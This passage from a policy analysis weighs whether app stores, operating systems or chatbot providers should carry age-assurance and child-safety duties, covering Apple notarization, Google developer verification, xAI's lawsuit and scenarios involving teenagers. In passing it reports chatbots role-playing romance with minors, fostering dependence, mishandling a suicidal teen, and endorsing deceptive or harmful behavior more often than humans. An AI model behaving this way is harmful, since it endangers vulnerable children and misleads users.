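2. Apple checks that the app works, describes itself accurately, respects privacy, contains no known malware and does not promote physical harm.
3. Apple encrypts and signs the app.
4. A marketplace that Apple has authorized offers it to users.
5. During installation, the phone checks that nobody has altered the app and that the request came through an authorized marketplace.

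If Apple later finds known malware in the app, it can stop the app from launching on phones that already have it. By contrast, an app that Apple removes from its own store generally keeps working on phones that already have it.

Apple enforces its content policies only in the App Store. Its guidelines mark the rules that also bind notarized apps, and the April 2026 version divided the ones that matter for chatbots like this:

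| Rule | App Store | Notarized apps elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1.4, overtly sexual material | Banned | No rule |
| 1.2, filtering, reporting and blocking for user-generated content | Required | Not required |
| 4.7.1, the same safeguards for chatbots inside a host app | Required | Not required |
| 4.7.5, age restriction for chatbots above the app's rating | Required | Required |
| 2.3.6, honest answers on the age-rating form | Required | Required |
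| 1.4, risk of physical harm | Apple may reject the app | Apple may reject the app |
| 2.3.1(a), hidden features (now 2.5.19) | Banned | Banned |

Apple has revised the guidelines twice since then, so some of these markings may have changed. In June it replaced references to the EU and Japan with "some markets and certain platforms", according to ConductAtlas (2026).

Under these rules, a chatbot made for explicit role-play cannot enter the App Store but could pass notarization. Pornography apps have already taken this route. Apple complained in December 2025 that they had reached iPhones in Europe, and by June 2026 it had added Japan to the complaint (Apple, 2026). Developers must still give these apps an age rating. In Brazil, a rival marketplace would presumably have to check ages too, because the country's child protection statute covers app stores in general.

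In October 2026 Apple announced a ban on apps that help people traffic humans or exploit children, for example by carrying child sexual abuse material. Apple now removes these apps from its own store and keeps them out of other stores. The ban would clearly cover a "nudify" app that makes sexual images of children, but an app that undresses only adults could apparently still be offered in other stores unless it broke another notarization rule. It is uncertain whether Apple would apply the ban to a romantic chatbot that knowingly accepts thirteen-year-olds, because abuse material is the only example of exploitation Apple gives.

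### Google's developer verification

Android has long let people install apps from outside Google Play (sideloading). Google is now requiring developers to prove their identity and register their apps with it, wherever they distribute them. If they don't, people can't install those apps through the normal process on Google-certified phones.

Google's developer verification requirement took effect on September 30, 2026, in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, for Google Play and six stores run by phone makers such as Samsung and Xiaomi. *Android developer verification* (Forsythe, 2026), by a Google manager of Android app safety, set out that schedule. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that from January 2027 Google will extend the requirement to all countries and, over several months, to every source of apps. Registered apps already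 account for more than 99% of Android installations.

Experienced users will still be able to install unregistered apps, either from a computer with a developer tool or on the phone through a longer procedure that includes a 24-hour wait (Simons, 2026, *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*). Google designed that procedure to stop scammers who pressure people into installing something at once, but it would delay a determined teenager by only a day. Students and hobbyists can also share an app with up to 50 devices without showing a government ID.

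For apps distributed outside Google Play, Google checks the developer's identity but does not review the content. A company that registers under its real name can therefore offer a sexual chatbot there, much as it could before. The identity check should be more useful against developers who return under a new name each time a store expels them, because on Android they would need a new identity as well as a new account.

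Google's argument for verification concerns malware. Forsythe reported in March that Google had found over 90 times more malware from sideloaded sources than on Google Play. That is a good reason to identify developers but poor evidence about chatbots. A companion chatbot that encourages a lonely child to depend on it contains no malicious code, and would pass a malware scan whether it was sideloaded or installed from Google Play.

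### Assistants that belong to the phone's maker

Siri AI, Apple's new conversational assistant, comes with the iPhone's operating system. Users do not download it from the App Store, so they never see a store rating for it, and no parent has to approve the installation. Apple does not offer it to children under 13. It is also unavailable on iPhones in the EU, where Apple says it is trying to work out with the authorities how to offer it.

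The fifteen-year-old can therefore use Siri AI without passing any of the store checks that a rival chatbot faces. That may be harmless if Apple has built a careful assistant, but Apple itself judges whether the assistant is careful enough, and it also decides whether the rival gets into the store. Google is in the same position with Gemini and Google Play. Laws do not always close this gap. Utah's law covers pre-installed apps, but Australia's code for app stores leaves out a store's own apps.

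Apple is also gaining a new way to favor some apps over others. It now lets developers connect their apps to Siri AI, which can then carry out requests inside them. Apple tells developers that customers will discover apps "just by asking". If people find apps that way, which app the assistant chooses will matter as much as a place in search results. Apple has not yet published the full terms. In Japan, it already lets users open a rival voice assistant with the iPhone's side button.

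Apple has overlapping interests in its dealings with OpenAI. It built ChatGPT into the iPhone and now offers an assistant that competes with it. In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had used stolen trade secrets to "jumpstart its hardware efforts" (Zimmermann, 2026, *Apple sues OpenAI over 'pervasive' theft of trade secrets*). Apple still reviews ChatGPT's updates for the App Store.

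None of this proves that Apple has ever decided a review unfairly to hurt a competitor, but outsiders can seldom tell. For example, Apple warned xAI about Grok in private, so other providers could not judge whether Apple would have treated its own product the same way.

### xAI's suit against Apple

xAI did accuse Apple of favoring a rival. In August 2025 it and X Corp sued Apple and OpenAI in Fort Worth, Texas, seeking billions of dollars over the decision to build ChatGPT into the iPhone, as Constantin (2026), in *xAI dismisses its Apple claims*, recounts. They alleged a conspiracy to monopolize the markets for smartphones and AI chatbots, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's X Corp, SpaceXAI resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026). They also accused Apple of suppressing apps like Grok in the App Store, reports Bonk (2026), in *Elon Musk's X Corp and SpaceXAI just moved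 to dismiss their lawsuit*.

Apple and OpenAI denied the claims and replied that their arrangement was never exclusive.

On September 14, 2026, the two Musk companies asked the judge to dismiss their claims against Apple, but their case against OpenAI continues. Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms* reports that the settlement with Apple is confidential and that the court has refused to let OpenAI see it, finding it irrelevant to the remaining claims. The dismissal leaves the accusation about Grok undecided, and other chatbot providers do not know whether Apple promised xAI anything about ranking or review.

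Grok's developer was suing Apple in January 2026, when Apple had to decide what to do about Grok's sexual images. Apple could have seemed to be retaliating if it removed the app, or afraid of a bigger lawsuit if it kept it. A regulator without a competing product would not have had either problem.

### Competition law and the single checkpoint

Competition regulators want phones to have more than one store, while much child safety law relies on a store's ability to act as a checkpoint. Apple uses that checkpoint role to argue against more stores, saying that notarization is less thorough than full review, that other stores may carry illicit or harmful apps, and that children will face new risks. Its pornography example is real, and the table of notarization rules shows why a sexual chatbot could follow.

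The EU's Digital Markets Act forced Apple to admit other stores, but it lets Apple protect the integrity of its devices and operating system with measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate. Japan's act also accepts the protection of minors as a reason for a restriction, if Apple could not easily achieve the same thing another way. Under this approach, safety can justify a particular safeguard, such as notarization, but does not allow Apple to keep every other store off the phone.

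The safeguards for children that Apple describes in Japan and Brazil deal mostly with payments. In Brazil, App Store apps that accept forms of payment other than Apple's must involve a parent before anyone under 18 buys something, and may not send minors to a website to pay. Japan's ban on such links applies only to children under 13. Neither safeguard limits what a chatbot from another marketplace may write to a child.

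The European Union's Digital Markets Act lists virtual assistants among the services it can regulate, but the European Commission has never designated one. In March 2026, broadcasters asked the Commission to designate assistants including Siri. In a review the next month, the Commission called the law "well-suited" to the rise of AI and saw no need to amend it. Designating Siri could help rival chatbots compete on the iPhone, but it would not make any of them safer for teenagers.

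Failures in Apple's own store controls weaken its case. Outside researchers found dozens of "nudify" apps in the App Store, and Talkie reached children there despite an 18+ label. Apple also loses less control to rival stores than its warnings suggest. Rival stores handle very few app downloads in the UK, whereas people spend more than half of their chatbot time on the web, which no competition regulator had to open. A rival store could even be stricter than Apple, for instance by listing only chatbots that its staff had tested with children's accounts.

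One possible compromise, modeled on Apple's October ban, is to apply a few content rules to apps in every store. A ban on nonconsensual intimate imagery of adults would be an obvious addition. But each new rule would give Apple more say over what its competitors may sell, so regulators would have to make sure Apple applied the same rules to its own apps and assistant.

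## Deciding where to place the duty

Apple tells competition regulators that its store protects children, but it tells legislators that the store should not have to verify everyone's age. Most companies in this debate favor an arrangement that leaves the hardest work to someone else. Some of their arguments are good, but their self-interest is a reason to check them.

### The case for checks at the store

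Meta, X and Snap want app stores to verify users' ages. In a joint statement on Utah's law, which Jones quotes, they said parents want "a one-stop shop" for verifying a child's age and approving downloads. Pinterest has joined Meta and X in backing the federal App Store Accountability Act, according to TechRadar's *US Congress to consider App Store age verification measures* (2025).

The three companies behind the Utah statement all offer users a chatbot: Meta's assistant in WhatsApp, Snapchat's My AI, and Grok on X. If the law regulates only the app store, a parent approves the app, but the company takes on few new duties regarding what its chatbot writes.

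Their best argument holds whatever their motives. If every app had to check ages separately, Thayer argues, adults would have to show identity documents repeatedly, often to contractors they had never heard of. Thayer adds that social networks set a minimum age of 13 but don't really enforce it. With an age signal from the store, they could no longer claim not to know that a user was too young.

The argument is weaker where Thayer writes that the stores "already have all this age information". Many accounts hold only a birth date that somebody typed in. Texas requires more, so Apple and Google must collect new information from many adults. Knowing a user's age also does not protect anyone unless the company has to act on it.

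In March 2026, the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, published a model federal law that would require a parent's consent for every download and purchase. A developer that relied in good faith on the store's age data and followed accepted rating standards would be protected from liability under the model law, but not under other laws. The model law contains no rules on what a chatbot may write to a minor.

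### What Apple and Google propose instead

In December 2025, Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, told members of a House committee that parents should be able to state a child's age without documents and decide whether developers receive the age range, according to MacRumors' *Tim Cook Goes to Washington to Fight App Store Age Verification Legislation*. Apple would focus on confirming that the person who sets up a child's account is an adult. MacRumors adds that Apple does not want legal responsibility for verifying ages, obtaining consent or policing developers.

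That approach works for accounts that parents create, but it does little about accounts that teenagers open alone with a false birth year, which most need a check.

Google's plan gives more of the work to developers. In *Google's legislative proposal for keeping kids safe online* (Ghanem, 2025), only developers of apps that may be risky for minors would request an age signal, and they would get it only with permission from the user or a parent. They would then have to apply suitable protections. Ghanem notes that the developer of a weather app doesn't need to know that a user is a child. Google released the plan while lobbying state legislators against bills with language that Meta backed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Fights Meta-Backed App Store Restrictions in Statehouses* (2025).

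The plan depends on developers admitting that their apps are risky, and the owner of a companion app might not. A teenager could also withhold permission. Google later praised California's AB 1043, even though it makes every developer request the signal, including the makers of weather apps. But the law also lets Google accept a typed birth date, which is much less work than verifying ages in Texas. Meta supported the California and Utah bills, which both move the age check out of Meta's own apps.

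In Congress, the Parents Over Platforms Act competes with the store bill. Trusted Future's leaflet supporting the act, *Age Range Solutions* (2026), describes a framework built on Apple's and Google's existing age-range tools. Parents would get central controls at the store, and apps would turn on safety features without "intrusive age checks".

### AI companies and child-safety groups

OpenAI accepts that chatbot providers should have a duty. In a letter to California's governor, OpenAI (2026) supported Adam's Law, including its requirements that providers determine users' ages, assess risks before release and undergo independent audits. It wants protections for users aged 13 to 17 to apply automatically, and it wants teenagers to keep their access. It reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, skill-building or productivity.

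OpenAI had already built an age-prediction system and a teenage version of ChatGPT, so the law will probably cost it less than a rival starting from nothing. Its record is also mixed. *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025), from Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's office, accuses it of opposing AB 1064, a bill that would have kept minors away from companion chatbots foreseeably capable of certain harms. The governor vetoed that bill. OpenAI may have changed its mind, or it may prefer a law that regulates teenagers' use to one that could end it.

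Anthropic bars all minors from using Claude, and in some states it relies on age information from app stores to enforce that rule. So even a provider that takes full responsibility for its own age limit may want help from the store.

Child-safety groups have backed laws that regulate app stores as well as laws that regulate AI companies. Some filed a brief supporting the Texas store law. Common Sense Media (2026) wrote a California ballot measure, with OpenAI's support, that would have required AI companies to use age assurance, prevent simulated romance with children and submit to audits. LAist reported that other advocates objected to Common Sense negotiating alone with OpenAI. Common Sense and OpenAI halted the effort, and legislators built on its framework in Adam's Law.

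A group can support both kinds of duty. Children Now sponsored AB 1043, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1043*, and also supported Adam's Law while urging legislators to strengthen it. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, opposed an early version of AB 1043 but offered to support Adam's Law if legislators strengthened it, according to the Assembly privacy committee's analysis. Oakland Privacy, at least, found rules on the product easier to accept than an age signal from every phone.

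### Objections to any age check

Some groups dislike both approaches. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1043*, the technology industry groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress opposed AB 1043 even though it requires no proof of age. TechNet also raised concerns about Adam's Law, mainly its overlap with SB 243.

Reason Foundation's *The App Store Accountability Act would undermine privacy and parental choice* makes the libertarian case against the act. Reason warns that stores would collect identity documents and face scans that attract hackers, and that parents would think the problem was solved while children used browsers instead. It prefers existing voluntary controls.

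Age checks can endanger privacy. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that an intruder had obtained images of identity documents belonging to about 70,000 accounts from an age-assurance contractor. But these checks were for a single service, so the breach also supports Thayer's argument for fewer checks. Cryptographic proofs of age could reduce the risk under either arrangement, once enough people have them.

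Reason's alternative relies on the voluntary controls on smartphones, which fewer than half of parents use. It therefore leaves out many children, perhaps including those whose parents are least involved.

### What Virginia's study recommends

Staff of Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science weighed many of these arguments in a study of SB237, a bill much like the Texas and Utah laws. They found good evidence of the problem but no evidence that store-level checks would solve it. No state's law had been in effect long enough to evaluate, and none required companies to collect the data an evaluation would need. The staff thank Google, Amazon and three industry associations for background information, along with unnamed child-safety advocates and the office of the bill's sponsor. That list leans toward opponents of such bills, but the study's conclusions are cautious enough that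 this probably matters little.

The closest real-world evidence comes from Australia's ban on social media accounts for children under 16. Researchers at the University of Newcastle surveyed adolescents before the ban and three months after it began. More than 85% of respondents under 16 were still using restricted services, although two-thirds had encountered an age check, most commonly a request to state their age. In a separate survey of children who still used the services, only 4% to 5% had used a VPN, which disguises a user's location, or a similar tool.

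Australia puts that duty on the social networks themselves, so these results are a warning against leaving providers to establish age with weak methods. They don't show that a store would do better, since a store that accepted typed birth dates would presumably fail in the same way.

The study also raises doubts about asking parents to approve everything. In a 2023 Pew survey, 76% of parents called managing their child's phone time important or a top priority, but only 47% limited it, and 43% found the task hard. People who receive many consent requests often approve them without reading them, though it is unknown whether parents would do the same with app downloads.

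The study does not recommend requiring any one model of age assurance. It offers five options:

- Independent auditors check age ratings and content descriptions.
- Parental controls start at their strictest setting, and companies test with parents whether people can use them.
- Users get a clear way to report wrong ratings and misleading descriptions.
- Parents must consent only if an app's rating is above the child's age category or the app involves purchases.
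- Stores publish figures on checks, consent requests, refusals and complaints.

Under the consent option, a 15-year-old could download a free dictionary without a parent's permission but would need it for a companion chatbot rated 18+. Parents would get fewer requests and might read them more carefully. Adults would gain less, because the store would still need everyone's age to determine when to ask a parent.

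For chatbots, the words "involves purchases" matter more than the rating. ChatGPT and most of its rivals sell subscriptions in their apps, so a parent would have to approve them even when the rating suited the child. But a free companion chatbot that acts as a devoted best friend and carries a 9+ rating would need no approval from a teenager's parent. Auditing the rating would not change that, because it could be correct under Apple's definitions.

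### Three arrangements on the same tests

The table compares a store-level duty like the one in Texas, a provider-level duty in which the provider also establishes the user's age, and a shared duty similar to California's plan. In the shared version, the operating system sends an age signal and the provider must make the chatbot safe.

| Test | Store-level | Provider-level | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
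| Coverage | Apps from the store, but not websites | Apps and websites, if the provider obeys | The same, with a signal mainly in apps |
| Knowledge of what the chatbot says | Almost none | As much as the provider chooses to look for | The same as provider-level |
| Accuracy of age | Good if the store verifies; wrong on a borrowed phone | Varies by method; conversations can add evidence | Two sources, if the law lets one correct the other |
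| Privacy | Few companies hold proof of age, but many apps may receive an age range | Each provider collects its own evidence | Least collection if only apps that need the signal get it |
| Burden on adults | Proof of age to open an account, whatever they download | Checks only for covered chatbots | A birth date, plus proof in some cases |
| Burden on small developers | Tracking consent and changes for every app | Age checks, safety work and perhaps audits | Safety work, with a ready-made signal |
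| Parents' capacity to decide | A veto over the app, with little information about conversations | Settings inside the chatbot, if the parent links an account | The same settings, with a veto at the store if the parent turns it on |
| Who answers for harm to a child | The store for a missed check; the provider only in part | The provider | The provider for the product; less clear if the signal is wrong |

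The strongest reason not to rely on the store alone is that it doesn't know what is said in the conversation. Winecoff and Cooper (2026), in *Assigning Responsibility for Age Assurance*, note that a store or operating system can only block or allow a whole app, while a family may want to keep the tools for schoolwork and turn off other features. Some harms also come from the ordinary tone of the replies, which no age rating measures. The Assembly committee cites a Stanford study in which AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49% more often than human answers did.

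The provider's advantage comes with a loss of privacy. To predict age from behavior, the provider has to analyze how both adults and children use the chatbot. When OpenAI announced its age-prediction system in 2025, it said it would "prioritize safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teens", according to *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

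Small developers have a fair complaint wherever the duty is placed. American Innovators Network argued that Adam's Law would impose disproportionate costs on startups. Winecoff and Cooper suggest limiting safety duties to services that reach many users or pose the greatest risks. For chatbots, those two criteria can cover different companies, because a small companion app may be riskier for a lonely teenager than a general chatbot with a billion users. Exempting small firms from audits for a few years is easier to defend than exempting them from the ban on simulated romance.

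### A 12-year-old doing homework

A 12-year-old boy wants help with fractions from the hypothetical general chatbot, which in this example has no romantic persona. The app is rated 13+, and its terms set a minimum age of 13.

Under the store-level duty, his mother sees the request and approves it. The provider then receives a signal that he is under 13. Its terms exclude him, and federal privacy law requires a parent to consent to the collection of his data separately from the download. A cautious provider will turn him away despite his mother's approval. According to the Virginia study, age signals can create duties like this for developers who never wanted to know a user's age.

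If the provider has to establish age without help, a child may enter a false birth year and get the adult version. The provider might detect this by predicting age from the child's questions, but many parents also ask about schoolwork such as fractions.

The shared duty gives the provider a better chance of recognizing him as a child. The provider could then offer him a version for younger children with his mother's consent, but it does not have to, and excluding him may be cheaper. None of the three arrangements requires a company to build a chatbot that suits a 12-year-old. If providers turn him away often enough, he will probably learn to lie about his age and lose whatever protection telling the truth would have given him.

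### A 15-year-old in a romantic role-play

If a 15-year-old girl who wants an AI boyfriend tries to install a dedicated companion app, the store-level duty works fairly well, because her father sees an 18+ label and will probably refuse. If he approves without reading the label, the Texas law allows her to install the app.

A duty on app stores doesn't protect a girl whose father has already approved a general chatbot for schoolwork, if that chatbot will play the role of her boyfriend when asked. It also doesn't protect her if she uses a companion chatbot through its website. Talkie, a companion app, was labeled 18+ in both Apple's and Google's stores, and thousands of children reportedly used it anyway.

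A provider-level duty, such as the limit on simulated romance in Adam's Law, covers the role-play itself, both on the phone and on the web. The duty fails if the provider mistakes a teenager for an adult. Enforcing it could also hurt a teenager who has come to depend on the character, since some teenagers describe real distress when a companion disappears. A careful provider would end the romance but still allow other kinds of conversation.

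The shared duty should be the strongest here, because the provider gets an age signal before she types anything. But if she set up the phone herself with her father's birth year, the signal identifies her as an adult. According to Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety*, California requires developers to treat the signal as the "primary indicator" of age unless they have clear and convincing information that it is wrong. Three references to her tenth-grade teacher might not meet that standard, in which case the shared duty could protect her less well than a provider relying on its own judgment.

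### A 17-year-old in a crisis

A 17-year-old girl is thinking about suicide and wants to talk to a chatbot. She is afraid of her father, who would refuse consent.

The store-level duty could harm this girl, because she can't install the app without asking him, and the request might prompt questions she can't safely answer. The Texas exemption for certain emergency apps probably wouldn't cover a general chatbot. She can still open the chatbot's website, which the duty doesn't cover, so the gap that weakens the duty for the 15-year-old helps her.

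Her father's refusal might also protect her if the chatbot handles a crisis as badly as Adam Raine's parents allege ChatGPT did. Whether access helps her depends on how well the chatbot responds, which the company that runs the store does not know.

A provider-level duty can require a good response without asking a parent first. It matters whether that response alerts a parent or connects the child to a crisis line. Under the June 2026 version of Adam's Law, a provider would by default have notified a linked parent within 12 hours of signs of a substantial risk, according to the committee's analysis. The final law lets the provider connect the child directly to a crisis line instead, without notifying a parent, even when the threat is credible and imminent (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026).

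The provider could still fail her by choosing the alert without considering her situation at home. The one-hour limit on a child's session could also end the conversation at the wrong moment, so the provider would have to keep the crisis line available afterward.

The shared duty adds less in this case than in the others. California and New York already require providers to give a crisis service referral to any user who expresses suicidal thoughts, regardless of age. A legislature can therefore require the most useful protection for this girl without making anyone prove their age.

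### Separating the age check from the safety of the chatbot

Much of the dispute comes from treating two jobs as one: establishing the user's age and making the chatbot suitable for that user. Thayer's argument for a single check concerns the first job, while Ghanem's argument that developers know their apps best concerns the second. Both can be right, and combining them comes close to what Winecoff and Cooper recommend. Operating systems would supply an age signal to apps with a legal duty to use it. Developers would stay accountable for the result and could choose another source of age information.

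Their plan needs some changes for chatbots. They would limit the operating system's duty to phones and tablets, because they expect features such as nighttime notifications to do most of their harm there. But people spend more than half of their generative AI time on websites, and a student may use a homework chatbot on a laptop. Their plan is also meant for products that can offer teenagers a safer version. A companion built entirely around sexual role-play has no such version, so blocking teenagers from downloading it is a sensible part of keeping them safe.

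Lawmakers who separate the jobs must still decide how much proof of age to require. Adam's Law will probably lead to weaker age checks in apps than on the web. For apps, Eichen and Leong expect providers to rely largely on the operating system's signal, which can be based on a birth date that nobody checked. On the web, providers must reasonably determine that a user is not a minor, and California's proposed rules would not let them rely on self-declaration. A teenager might therefore need a face scan to use a chatbot's website but go through no check in its app.

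It also leaves open whether parents should have a veto. A parent may object to a chatbot that is safe, and lawmakers have to decide how much that objection counts when the child is 12 and when the child is 17. The Texas law treats both ages alike. Under the June version of Adam's Law, providers had to let parents turn off access for children under 16, but not for older teenagers. That seems closer to how most families give teenagers more freedom as they grow up.

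Responsibility for a wrong age signal is the hardest to divide. California's law excuses good-faith errors in the signal, according to the Virginia study. If a 15-year-old's phone identifies her as an adult and a chatbot then harms her, Apple can reply that it passed on the age it was given, and the chatbot's provider can reply that the law required it to treat that age as the primary indicator. Both companies may have followed the law, and her family might be unable to hold either one responsible for the mistake.

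Utah's rule that a developer must start from the lower of two conflicting ages could reduce that risk. If legislators applied it to ages predicted from conversations, and for as long as the person uses the chatbot, a provider could not rely on a signal that the user is an adult while its own system marked the user as a probable child. But more adults would get the teenage version by mistake, and some would have to prove their age to leave it.
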